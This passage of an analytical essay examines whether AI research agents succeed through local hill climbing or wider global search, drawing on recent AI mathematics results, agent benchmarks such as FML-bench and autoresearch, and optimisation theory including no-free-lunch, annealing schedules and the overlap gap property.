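People seem to have contributed little to most of these searches. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. On average, a result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis did not follow the standard procedure and probably took much more computing. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs, so outsiders cannot check whether the other prompts contained hints.

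### The Riemann hypothesis

People played a much larger part in the proof of the full hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude in November. Alpöge chose the approach, which derives from an argument Sergei Stepanov made in a simpler setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov built a function that equals zero at every point he wanted to count. A function of limited complexity can have only a limited number of zeros, so this bounds the number of points. The bound becomes sharp if each zero is repeated, a property called multiplicity. Repeated zeros are detected by differentiating the function, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

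Alpöge was working on a way to combine two different ideas in a small example, and steered the work towards a similar full-scale problem. Theta lifts, which carry functions with one kind of symmetry to functions with another, served as the substitute for multiplicity. Each lift reproduces only a little of it, so the proof needs a chain of them. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, and Alpöge says this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians the most.

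A person chose the region of the search space for this proof, and Claude then made long moves inside it. The proof derives from a known principle, but it does more than recombine known ideas. One of the ideas in the small example was already new, and Claude went furthest in a part of number theory where Alpöge has little expertise. Alpöge had also recognised Stepanov's argument, without the multiplicity, in an earlier OpenAI proof.

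Anthropic recounts that Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attack the hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which tested conjectures numerically and reviewed one another's work. It found a new lower bound, a much smaller result than the one it had set out to prove. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, which seems to have helped Claude get past its initial doubt that it could make progress. Anthropic adds that subagents then proved the finding again from scratch and checked 54 papers to see whether it was already known.

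The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because the two efforts differed in more than Alpöge's guidance. It does show how many failures a published success can leave out, since a reader who saw only the new bound would not guess that 650 ideas had failed.

### Successes without the failures

A single success proves that an AI system can find a distant solution. Judging how reliably it does so also requires the number of failures, which companies seldom publish. Anthropic's statement on the ETH algorithm gives the size of the successful run but not the number of unsuccessful runs.

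OpenAI did release one such figure in October. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the company's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 in the release are about 9% of the total. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all attempts. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the day unforgettable, but in *Open No More* (2026) he also gave the low success rate as a reason not to think that AI was solving everything.

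A 9% success rate can describe two very different systems. One has a 9% chance on each problem every time it tries. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.09)^n

which passes 90% after 25 attempts. The other system solves the same 9% of problems every time and never solves the rest, however often it tries. The first would be a reliable global searcher, given enough computing power. The second would find distant solutions only where its training happened to put them within reach. One overall percentage cannot tell them apart, and repeated runs on the failed problems could.

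The success rate also depends heavily on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. According to a rumour passed on by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the ten problems that OpenAI solved around the start of August came from about 500 attempts, a success rate of 2%. A fixed set of problems avoids this difficulty. In early 2026, an OpenAI model still in training attempted First Proof, a set of ten research questions whose answers the organisers had withheld. OpenAI estimated that the model solved two at first and at least three more as training continued.

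The most useful test would use unsolved problems, chosen in advance, with the same budget for each. Burnham introduces such a test in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. It has 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each within a fixed budget, and every failure counts.

### What exact checking makes possible

Mathematics has an advantage that most research lacks, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. A system can therefore generate a great many arguments and keep the rare valid one.

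Suppose, for example, that a system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are right. An exact checker passes only those 20. An experiment that passes all the right proposals but also 5% of the wrong ones lets through another 49. Only 29% of the proposals that pass are then right, even though the system searches just as widely. Agents' difficulties with machine-learning research are therefore compatible with great success in mathematics.

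Even in mathematics, the statement being checked has to be the right one. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that if someone translates a theorem into Lean wrongly, Lean can verify a different theorem from the one intended. Szeider examined the Lean statement for OpenAI's ETH result and found it correct, with a slightly weaker running time. About 42% of the results in the October release came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the release's proofs and repaired 14 others.

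A checker can confirm a finished lemma, but it cannot guide the search for one, because it does not score how promising a partial proof is. Checking explains how a model can discard thousands of bad ideas, but not how it finds the good one. The mathematical results support the argument from prior knowledge better than AlphaEvolve's do, because the models had no steadily rising score to follow.

Proving a theorem also requires less than global search in the strict sense. Any valid proof is enough, however long, so the system can stop at the first one it finds. Someone who wants the fastest kernel or the most effective drug cannot stop at the first valid solution, because it may be far worse than the best. The simpler refutations of ETH that followed within days show that the AI systems had found good regions without finding the best proofs in them.

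### Many old problems in a few months

Supporters of this view can reply that the failures matter less when so many long-open problems are solved in quick succession. Ten were solved around the start of August, and Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* lists some of them. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) discusses one of the ten, a problem about quantum games that Yuen had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. OpenAI began training another model on 28 August, and by 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. After the October release and the refutation of ETH, an AI proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009 (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!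 (By AI, of course)*).

Luck cannot be the main explanation for hundreds of successes that took an average of about three hours of computing each. Specialists also did not expect some of the problems to be solved soon. In January 2026 Gasarch still thought that the Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years. But a success rate of 9% is far from reliable, and speed alone does not show that a solution was distant. Some of the October results finished work that people had nearly completed. Aaronson mentions one in quantum complexity that many colleagues had been closing in on, and another that settled an exponent already known to lie between 3 and 4.

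Independent discoveries by rival companies would be better evidence of reliability. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different bounds, so they are not identical arguments. If neither company had a hint from the other, two systems independently solved a problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

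It can be hard to establish whether there were hints. When OpenAI announced that its model had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that rumours of a method he had been developing with Alpöge had reached the company first. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The dispute matters because even a vague rumour can indicate which region to try, and finding the right region is the hard part of a global search.

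P versus NP remains open. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) wrote on 4 November that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but still believed that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP appeared 19 days later. Theorists had long regarded that result as an easier problem to solve before P versus NP.

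## The view that repeated local improvement is enough

Most research projects, unlike attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis, try to make a program faster, a model more accurate or a process cheaper. In such work, small gains multiply. Fifty changes that each speed up a program by 2% make it 2.7 times as fast. On this view, an agent that keeps finding small improvements loses little by being poor at global search.

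The best evidence that small gains add up comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, or about 4.6% per record. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as upgrading a library or adapting a known schedule, account for a factor of about 21. Deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

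But a shallow change can depend on much earlier work. Record 12 gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a sophisticated, newly released library. By METR's count, ideas taken directly from papers and libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, and ideas invented for the speedrun for only a 1.6-fold one. The contributors could advance in small steps partly because researchers elsewhere had already searched widely. The supply of ready-made ideas also seems to have shrunk. Only one of the first 20 records was a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That early invention was the Muon optimiser, which the developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 have since adopted.

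Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four are shallow or moderate, but so are many recent human records, and METR considers four too few to show a difference.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, a hill-climbing program in which a language model proposes the changes. The agent may edit one file, which contains the code for training a small language model. It makes a change, trains the small model for about five minutes on one graphics processor, and tests it on text not used in training. The score is the average number of bits the small model needs to encode each byte of that text, so lower is better. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version. Autoresearch does not maintain a population of programs, and it has no rule for accepting a change that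 temporarily worsens the score.

VentureBeat reports that the agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in one overnight run of 126 experiments. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a longer run, in which the agent carried out 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model for internal company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

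Karpathy expects the method to spread to "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". He imagines swarms of agents that tune small models together and promote the best ideas to larger ones. Some critics said he had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of searching automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that those methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can search the internet.

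His answer points to a real difference from classical hill climbing, which is that the proposals need not be small even though the acceptance rule is greedy. *OpenJarvis* (2026), which describes a personal AI system that runs on the user's own devices, makes the same point about its own greedy search. A single proposal there can rewrite a prompt, change a tool's description and switch the software that runs the model. Success then depends on the model suggesting the right combination, and *OpenJarvis* offers no guarantee that it will.

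A greedy agent keeps every change that helps at the time and never rechecks it, though later changes can make it harmful. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran autonomous speedruns and then removed the accepted changes one at a time to test whether each still helped. The most thorough round of removals, which also retuned some settings, improved the record by about 20 training steps. Some of the accumulated changes had been making the result worse. The repair was itself a local search, so the finding is evidence against simple greedy search more than against the view that repeated local improvement is enough.

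### Six agents with the same language model

One agent's success cannot show whether a wider search would have done better. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared six agents that differed only in how they searched. All of them used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor and software for running experiments. The 18 tasks cover ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and learning from few examples, and each starts from an established method. Every agent had three runs of 100 experiments on each task, for a total of 324 runs.

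The score for a run is the improvement on hidden test data as a fraction of the possible range:

p̂ = max(0, (p_agent − p_baseline) / |p_best − p_worst|)

On one task, for example, 20 data holders train a shared image classifier, and the starting method is 45.3% accurate. Autoresearch raised this by 27.7 percentage points on average, which gives a score of 0.277. Three tasks have no natural worst value, so Zou and colleagues divide by the baseline instead. The overall averages therefore mix two kinds of scale.

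| Agent | How it searches | Average score | Reach | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal of past experiments | 0.193 | 139.6 | 1.45 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill climbing | 0.192 | 110.6 | 1.71 |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best program and repairs failed ones | 0.178 | 73.0 | 2.97 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution of several separate populations | 0.151 | 42.4 | 3.72 |
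| AI Scientist v1 | A batch of ideas, each developed separately | 0.132 | 122.6 | 1.78 |
| AIRA | Tree search that balances good branches against neglected ones | 0.132 | 71.2 | 2.75 |

The simplest agent came within 0.001 of the most elaborate one. Greedy search also clearly beat the evolutionary method and the tree search with the best theoretical grounding.

The last two columns describe where the agents went. A separate model converts each version of the code into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that programs with a similar flow of data lie close together. *Reach* is the greatest distance from the starting program at any point in the run. *Effective dimension* measures how many directions the search spread into:

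D = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the programs along the i-th main direction. If all the variation lies along one line, D is 1. If it is spread equally over four directions, D is 4.

Autoresearch travelled more than twice as far from the start as OpenEvolve, although OpenEvolve is designed to preserve variety. Hill climbing by a language model can evidently move far from the first program. The two leading agents both went far in a few directions, and across all 324 runs this pattern was associated with better scores. The rank correlation with the score was +0.115 for reach, −0.140 for effective dimension, and about zero for the number of distinct clusters of programs per experiment.

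These correlations are too weak to support much of the argument, since each accounts for no more than about 2% of the variation in rank. When Zou and colleagues split the tasks into two groups, neither correlation was statistically significant in either group. The distance measure is also flawed because it cuts long code into chunks and adds up their vectors. A program that simply grows longer therefore moves away from the baseline, perhaps always in much the same direction, so an agent could score as far-reaching and focused without changing its principle.

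### Dense and sparse opportunities

The two leaders nearly tied overall but differed widely on individual tasks. On a task to improve a method that learns from unlabelled images, the AI Scientist v2 raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and autoresearch by 0.3. On another, to train an image classifier under a fixed privacy budget, autoresearch gained 5.4 points and the AI Scientist v2 gained nothing. Autoresearch came first or last of the six on ten of the 18 tasks.

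Zou and colleagues explain this by how often a modest change to the code improves the result. When such improvements are common, a greedy agent makes one after another without wasting effort on uncertain directions. When they are rare, it stalls because it discards every change that does not improve the result immediately. An agent that keeps several lines of work open is then more likely to find further improvements.

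Zou and colleagues tested the explanation by calculating a density for each task. They added up the improvements over the baseline at every successful experiment and divided by the sum of those experiments' distances from the start, each measured as a fraction of the farthest distance the run reached. They split the tasks at the median density into nine dense and nine sparse ones. Autoresearch came first on the dense tasks, with an average score of 0.349. On the sparse tasks it scored 0.035 and came sixth of seven agents, including one that the researchers built. The AI Scientist v2 scored 0.067 on the sparse tasks, almost twice as much.

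The additional agent, AdaptiveSearch, begins exactly like autoresearch. It changes its method if its best score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 experiments, so it is greedy for at least the first half of the run. After the switch, it continues from up to three of its best programs in parallel. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others, and changing the value of a setting does not count. Within each branch, the agent then returns to hill climbing. If it has stalled close to the baseline, the software prompts it to try deeper changes. If it has stalled while trying many different directions, the software sends it back to the one that last worked.

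AdaptiveSearch had the highest average score, 0.208. It came first on the sparse tasks, where greedy search was weak, with 0.071, roughly double the greedy score. On the dense tasks, where greedy search was strong, it came second with 0.345, almost matching the greedy score. This supports a moderate form of the view, in which local search is enough until it stalls.

The support is preliminary. Zou and colleagues designed AdaptiveSearch after seeing the other agents' results and tested it on the same 18 tasks. Its guidance judges distance against the farthest point that any earlier run had reached on the task, which an agent facing a new problem would not know. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also removed some of the agents' original parts, including literature search, which is one way for an agent to find a distant idea.

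### Frequent small improvements

If local improvement is enough, the models that refine solutions most reliably should also finish with the best ones. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on eight tasks, including finding short routes through 60 cities, packing items into bins and discovering equations that fit data. Each model worked inside the same evolutionary loop. In each of 30 generations, the software picked parents from the best fifth of the current solutions, and the model wrote ten new solutions based on them. Each model ran twice on each task, which produced about 72,000 candidates in total.

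Some models that solved the tasks about equally well without search got very different final results with it. The successful ones had a higher "breakthrough rate", meaning that their generations more often beat the best solution so far. This rate explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's initial ability did. Novelty, the distance from a new solution to the most similar earlier one, explained almost none of it. On the 60-city problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro gradually narrowed its search to a small region of the solution space and kept improving, whereas Mistral 7B, which had started from a similar level, kept producing novel routes that were no better.

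A breakthrough can be small, but a run that sets many new records will naturally tend to end with a high one, so the finding is less surprising than it sounds. A second measure, the refinement rate, avoids some of this overlap. It is the share of new solutions that beat their own parents, whether or not they set a record. Zhang and colleagues found that this rate also strongly predicted the final result. Models that made larger changes to the parents did worse on average, but this effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for the refinement rate. Larger changes seem to have hurt results because they succeeded less often, so a model that could make them reliably would not necessarily do worse.

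Within a generation, novelty made a breakthrough more likely if the solutions as a whole were close together, but helped little if they were widely scattered.

To test whether refinement causes success or only correlates with it, Zhang and colleagues had a second model write some of the new solutions. This model was about as good at the task but worse at refining. Results on the route and packing problems got worse as its share of the solutions grew. The effect was weaker and less regular when the task was to improve a prompt. This is the study's best evidence that refinement causes success, though the researchers acknowledge that the second model may have differed in other ways too.

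The models are also old, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the strongest. A weak model's novel proposals are mostly bad, so the result may not carry over to a model that can reason its way to a distant solution. The loop also put novel solutions at a disadvantage, because it chose parents by score alone and discarded the lowest-scoring solutions when the population was full. A new principle with a poor first version would have had little chance to develop. Roberta Raileanu makes the same complaint about hill climbing. The experiment shows that novelty does not help in a system that selects only for immediate success.

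### Annealing with informed proposals

Classical optimisers use annealing and populations because random changes so easily leave a search stuck. Yitao Li, in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, tested whether these devices still help when a language model chooses the changes. Annealing always accepts an improvement, and accepts a worse solution with probability

P = exp((M_new − M_old) / T)

where M is the score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the run goes on. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote simple rules for diagnosing breast cancer from measurements of cells. T started at 0.054, so a new set of rules that got one more of the 114 validation cases wrong had an 85% chance of acceptance. By the seventh round the chance was down to 25%.

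Greedy search reached an average test accuracy of 95.9% in about three rounds, while annealing reached 94.1% in almost seven. On a second task, tuning a program that predicts income from census data, the two scored almost the same on a standard measure of accuracy (0.9314 and 0.9313), but annealing needed about 28 evaluations where greedy search needed 13. Li also tried three agents in parallel, each told to explore a different part of the space, but they drifted towards similar settings and needed 33 evaluations for the same result.

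Li's explanation is that the model only proposes solutions from a small, conventional part of the search space. If that part contains a single peak, there is no valley for annealing to cross, and accepting worse solutions wastes time. This is a good reason to prefer greedy search with such a model, but it also supports much of the case against local search, because the landscape as a whole may have many peaks that the model never visits. On the census task, CMA-ES found an unusual combination of settings that none of the agents tried, but it was better than the greedy average by only 0.0003.

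The results also fit poorly with the idea that small gains accumulate. On all four of Li's tasks, most of the improvement came in the first round. For instance, when the agent tuned the training of a small language model to classify reviews as positive or negative, its first proposal raised validation accuracy by about four percentage points and its second by less than half a point. The agent's success came mostly from prior knowledge of a good solution.

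Greedy search could also get stuck. In an image classification task, two of the three runs switched to a better optimiser and reached identical settings, with a test accuracy of 85.8%. The third kept the original optimiser, stopped after three rounds and finished at 84.1%, slightly below where it had started. With three runs per method and at most 16 settings to tune, the experiments are too small to show how often this happens. Li does not claim that the finding holds for problems with sharper local optima.

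### What all the agents missed

A tie between greedy search and tree search does not show that either came close to the best attainable score. All six agents in FML-bench relied on GPT-5.4 for their ideas. If GPT-5.4 never proposes the principle behind a better solution, every agent will miss that solution, however it chooses among the proposals. Two agents that both score 0.19 are tied whether the best attainable score is 0.20 or 0.60. The benchmark's scale does not show what the best attainable score is, because it runs up to a theoretical limit, such as 100% accuracy, which may be out of reach for any method.

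The same problem affects the division into dense and sparse tasks. Zou and colleagues note that their density reflects the improvements the agents found, not all those available. A task may look sparse because improvements are rare or because GPT-5.4 is bad at thinking of them.

Telling whether a run is stuck or has finished requires a reference solution, which is a good result from an independent source. Ran and colleagues use one for this purpose, and classical optimisers can provide a modest one for autoresearch. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave several methods 24 hours each on Karpathy's task, starting from a score of about 0.991. Autoresearch, with Claude Opus 4.6 free to edit the code, lowered the score to 0.9770 on average. TPE, a classical method that learns which settings tend to produce good results,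 reached 0.9768 by adjusting only 14 settings. Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model, reached 0.9739 with the same 14 settings and the same Claude model.

The greedy agent achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the hybrid did, although it could have found the better solution because it was able to change all 14 settings itself. This small shortfall fits the view that local search achieves most of the improvement. But a weaker agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-27B and could only suggest values for the 14 settings, hardly improved on the starting point, ending at 0.9904. Its steps were about a tenth as long as those of CMA-ES, and Ferreira and colleagues observed that it settled into a narrow region early.

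Comparing runs of the same agent can also show what one run has missed. Cai and colleagues started an agent eight times from the same point on a programming-contest problem. The runs' best scores levelled off between 68.3 and 100.0, and the gaps remained wide after much more computing. Someone who saw only the run that stopped at 68.3 might have concluded that small improvements had brought the agent to the best score it could reach.

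Restarts are the traditional remedy for local optima, and they still rely only on local search. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) describes a method that runs and restarts a set of hill-climbing chains. It uses a formula to choose which chain gets the next evaluation, balancing chains that have done well against those that have had few attempts. Restarting helps if different runs end in different places, as Cai and colleagues found, but it cannot supply an idea that the model never proposes.

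### Where small gains are plentiful

Defenders of local search can grant all this and reply that many useful tasks offer plenty of local improvements. Even old, heavily used software can have them. Lütke wrote the first version of Liquid, Shopify's template engine, in 2005. In 2026 he ran a variant of autoresearch on it and found dozens of tiny optimisations, which together made parsing and rendering templates 53% faster and cut memory allocations by 61% (Willison, 2026). An undiscovered design might be faster still, but Shopify benefits from these improvements even if nobody finds it.

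It is hard to say how common such tasks are. People tend to publicise the runs that worked, and FML-bench gives no estimate because its tasks are split at the median, so half count as dense by definition. The growing share of new inventions in the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that opportunities can also run out.

The reply also depends on short experiments. If one change in 35 helps, as in Karpathy's two-day run, an agent running five-minute experiments finds an improvement about every three hours. If each experiment took a week, finding an improvement would take about eight months. Karpathy's solution is to search on small models and apply the results to larger ones. That worked for his 20 changes, but the larger model was still fairly small, and METR warns that tricks found at the scale of the speedrun may not transfer to the most advanced models.

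## What theory says any search method can guarantee

Experiments cover only the agents and tasks tested, but a proof can establish what a method will achieve on every problem of a given kind. Some proven limits apply to any searcher that learns only from scores, whether it is a person, a classical optimiser or a language model. Others apply only to methods that move in small steps or respond gradually to changes in the problem, and a searcher that understands the problem's structure can sometimes avoid these limits.

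### The price of certainty

Suppose a method has to tune d settings, each between 0 and 1, and sees only the score of each combination it tries. With no further assumption it can guarantee nothing, because the best score might belong to a single untried combination. A mild assumption is that the score cannot change too quickly. Let the distance between two combinations be the largest difference in any one setting, and suppose the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance:

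|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ 2 · maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

A search can guarantee a result within 0.1 of the best by dividing the range of each setting into ten equal parts, which cuts the space into 10^d cubes with sides of 0.1, and testing the centre of each cube. Every point in a cube lies within 0.05 of the centre, so its score is at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 higher than the centre's. The best combination is in one of the cubes, so the best centre scores within 0.1 of it.

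Fewer than 10^d trials cannot give the same guarantee. Each trial rules out a score more than 0.1 higher than its own only within a distance of 0.05, in a cube of volume 1/10^d. With fewer trials, these cubes do not fill the space, so some point z lies more than 0.05 from every tried point. If every trial has returned a score of 0, the searcher cannot tell whether the landscape is flat or has a narrow peak at z that is higher than 0.1 and falls back to 0 before it reaches any tried point. Measuring slopes at the tried points would not help, because they are also zero. Choosing each trial based on earlier results would not help either, because those results are all the same.

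Two settings therefore need 100 trials, and six need a million. The classical methods that competed with autoresearch tuned 14 settings. If that landscape met the same slope condition, a guarantee would take 10^14 five-minute experiments, or nearly a billion years on one processor. For d settings, a slope limit L and a tolerance ε, the number of trials is about (L/2ε)^d, so halving the tolerance with 14 settings multiplies that number by 16,384. The classical methods found good settings within a day, but with no guarantee that much better ones did not exist.

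The bound applies equally to global and local search, but it no longer holds when the searcher has more information about the landscape. For example, if the landscape has a single peak and slopes up towards it from everywhere, a few measurements show which way to go.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search methods that never test the same solution twice will, on average, find equally good scores after the same number of trials. The average is over all possible problems, meaning every way of assigning scores to a finite set of solutions, with each weighted equally. If a method does better than average on some problems, it does worse on others by the same total amount.

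The eight strings of three bits show why. If each string scores either 0 or 1, there are 2^8 = 256 possible landscapes. Whichever string a method tests first scores 1 in half of them. Whichever string it tests next scores 1 in half of the landscapes consistent with the first result, and so on. After three trials, every method, even one that always moves to a neighbour of the worst string so far, has found a 1 in 224 of the 256 landscapes.

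This is because, in this average, the scores already seen carry no information about the unseen ones. NK landscapes in which every part affects every other have the same property, since each string has its own independent score. Hill climbing on such a landscape is on average no better than testing strings at random without repetition.

A method can therefore beat random search only if it suits the problems it is applied to, which makes prior knowledge about those problems decisive. Hill climbing relies on neighbours having similar scores, and a language model relies on the much richer assumption that a new problem resembles those in its training data, but either assumption can be wrong.

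The usual objection, and a strong one, is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. With strings of 100 bits and scores of 0 or 1, there are 2^(2^100) landscapes. A one-megabyte program contains about eight million bits, so programs of that size can define at most about 2^8,000,000 of them. Almost every landscape in the average is too irregular for anyone to write down, whereas the evaluator in a real problem is usually a fairly short program or a physical process with regular laws. Good general-purpose methods may well exist for such problems.

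But we can know that real problems have structure without knowing which structure they have. Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos*, a summary of a later paper by Wolpert, stresses that the theorems also help to analyse problems that are not uniformly distributed. In one of Wolpert's examples, without some assumption about the problems ahead, choosing the learning algorithm that does worst on data held back from training is just as good as the usual practice of choosing the one that does best. By the same reasoning, choosing a research agent by its benchmark score makes sense only if future tasks resemble the benchmark.

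### How many restarts are enough

If a good region is large, a search can find it without covering the whole space. Random restarts depend on this. If the global optimum's basin contains a share p of all starting points, the chance that at least one of n independent climbs reaches it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one start in 1,000 lies in the basin, the chance reaches 95% after 2,995 starts. In general it takes about 3/p.

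The formula does not include the number of dimensions or the distance to the optimum. Random restarts are therefore a form of global search, although each climb is local, and their limit is the size of the optimum's basin. The searcher rarely knows that size. If 3,000 climbs find nothing better, they are unlikely to have missed a better optimum whose basin covers a thousandth of the search space, but they could easily have missed one whose basin covers a millionth.

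Restarts can take more evaluations than trying every string. An NK landscape with 20 bits and full interaction has 1,048,576 strings and about 50,000 local optima, so the average basin contains 21 strings. If the best optimum had a basin of that size, a 95% chance of finding it would take about 150,000 climbs. Each climb must score at least its starting string and that string's 20 neighbours, so the search would take more than three million evaluations, about three times as many as scoring every string once.

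The formula also assumes that the starts are random. If a language model starts every run with the same conventional idea, it keeps returning to the same basin, and 3,000 runs may find little more than one would.

### Annealing and the depth of valleys

Simulated annealing is designed to cross valleys rather than restart. At temperature T, it accepts a drop of Δ in the score with probability exp(−Δ/T). In the three-bit example, the best step away from 001 lowers the score by 0.05. Annealing accepts that step with probability e^−1, or 37%, at a temperature of 0.05, and with probability e^−5, or 0.7%, at a temperature of 0.01. At high temperatures the search accepts most drops and does not settle on good solutions, while at low temperatures it behaves like hill climbing, so the result depends on how fast the temperature falls.

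In 1988 Bruce Hajek worked out exactly how slow the cooling must be, in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*. The depth of a local optimum is how far below it the search must go, on the easiest route, to reach something better. For 001 this is 0.05. Let d* be the depth of the deepest local optimum that is not a global one, and let the temperature at step t be

T(t) = c / log(1 + t)

The probability that the search is at a global optimum then approaches 1 if, and only if, c ≥ d*.

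The National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) explains the condition informally. On each attempt, the chance of escaping from the deepest trap is about exp(−d*/T(t)). With Hajek's schedule, this equals (1 + t)^(−d*/c). If c is at least d*, these chances add up to infinity over an endless run, so the search will always escape eventually. If c is smaller, the sum is finite and the search can stay trapped for ever.

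Hajek's theorem shows that small steps can lead to a global optimum, however far away it is. It has little practical use because the logarithmic cooling it requires is so slow. With d* = 0.5, cooling to a temperature of 0.01 takes about e^50, or 5 × 10^21, steps, which would take about 160,000 years at a billion solutions per second. In a finite space, trying every solution once gives a firmer guarantee and is often quicker. Practical annealing cools much faster, so it loses the guarantee.

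### When good solutions are far apart

*The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021) describes a more serious obstacle. A problem has the *overlap gap property* if any two near-optimal solutions are either very similar or very different. Formally, there are two distances ν₁ < ν₂ such that every pair of near-optimal solutions lies at most ν₁ apart or at least ν₂ apart, and pairs of both kinds exist. This is a stronger condition than having many local optima, because good solutions on an ordinary rugged landscape can lie at any distance from one another.

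One of Gamarnik's examples is number partitioning, which means splitting N items with random weights into two groups whose totals are as close as possible. There are 2^N splits, and the best typically leaves a difference of about √N · 2^(−N). A difference below √N · 2^(−0.75N) is still extremely small, and each split achieves it with a probability of about 2^(−0.75N), so there should be about 2^(0.25N) such splits.

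The distances between them follow from a similar count. For any split, about 2^(H(x)N) others place a fraction x of the items differently, where

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Each of these is also good with a probability of about 2^(−0.75N). The expected number of good pairs at distance x is therefore about

2^(0.25N) · 2^(H(x)N) · 2^(−0.75N) = 2^((H(x) − 0.5)N)

If x is below 11%, H(x) is below 0.5, so the number of pairs shrinks towards zero as N grows. With 1,000 items there are about 10^75 splits this good, but any two of them place at least about 110 items differently. A search that moves one item at a time must pass through much worse splits to get from one of these to another.

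Gamarnik uses such gaps to rule out *stable* algorithms, whose answers change only slightly when the problem does. The argument starts with two unrelated versions of a problem and turns the first into the second in many small steps. Where the argument works, near-optimal solutions to the two versions are far apart, and the gap persists for every version in between. To succeed on both, a stable algorithm must move from its answer to the first version to a distant answer to the second. Each change in its answer is smaller than the gap, so at some step the answer must fall inside the gap, where there are no near-optimal solutions. The algorithm therefore fails on at least one version.

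This class includes many methods that researchers use on random problems. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) lists Langevin dynamics, which moves downhill with random noise, and algorithms that calculate their answer with a simple polynomial. The theory also matches experience well. Despite decades of effort, the best known methods for finding a set of unconnected nodes in a large random network reliably reach only half the size of the largest such set. A version of the gap appears at exactly that size.

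Stability differs from local search, however, because it describes how an answer responds to a change in the problem rather than how far a search moves between candidates. A research agent may well be unstable, since changing one sentence in its instructions can lead it to write a completely different program. The theorem does not show that such an agent must fail.

### Solving the equations instead

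XOR-SAT is a problem with an overlap gap that a computer can nevertheless solve easily. Each condition fixes the XOR of several bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. A small example with four bits is:

- x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ = 1
- x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₄ = 0
- x₁ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄ = 0
- x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄ = 0

A string's score is the number of conditions it meets. The string 0000 scores 3, and changing any one bit lowers the score to 2 or less, so hill climbing stops there. Only 1110 meets all four conditions. Changing the first three bits of 0000 one at a time, in any order, gives scores of 2, then 1, then 4, so the score falls until the last step.

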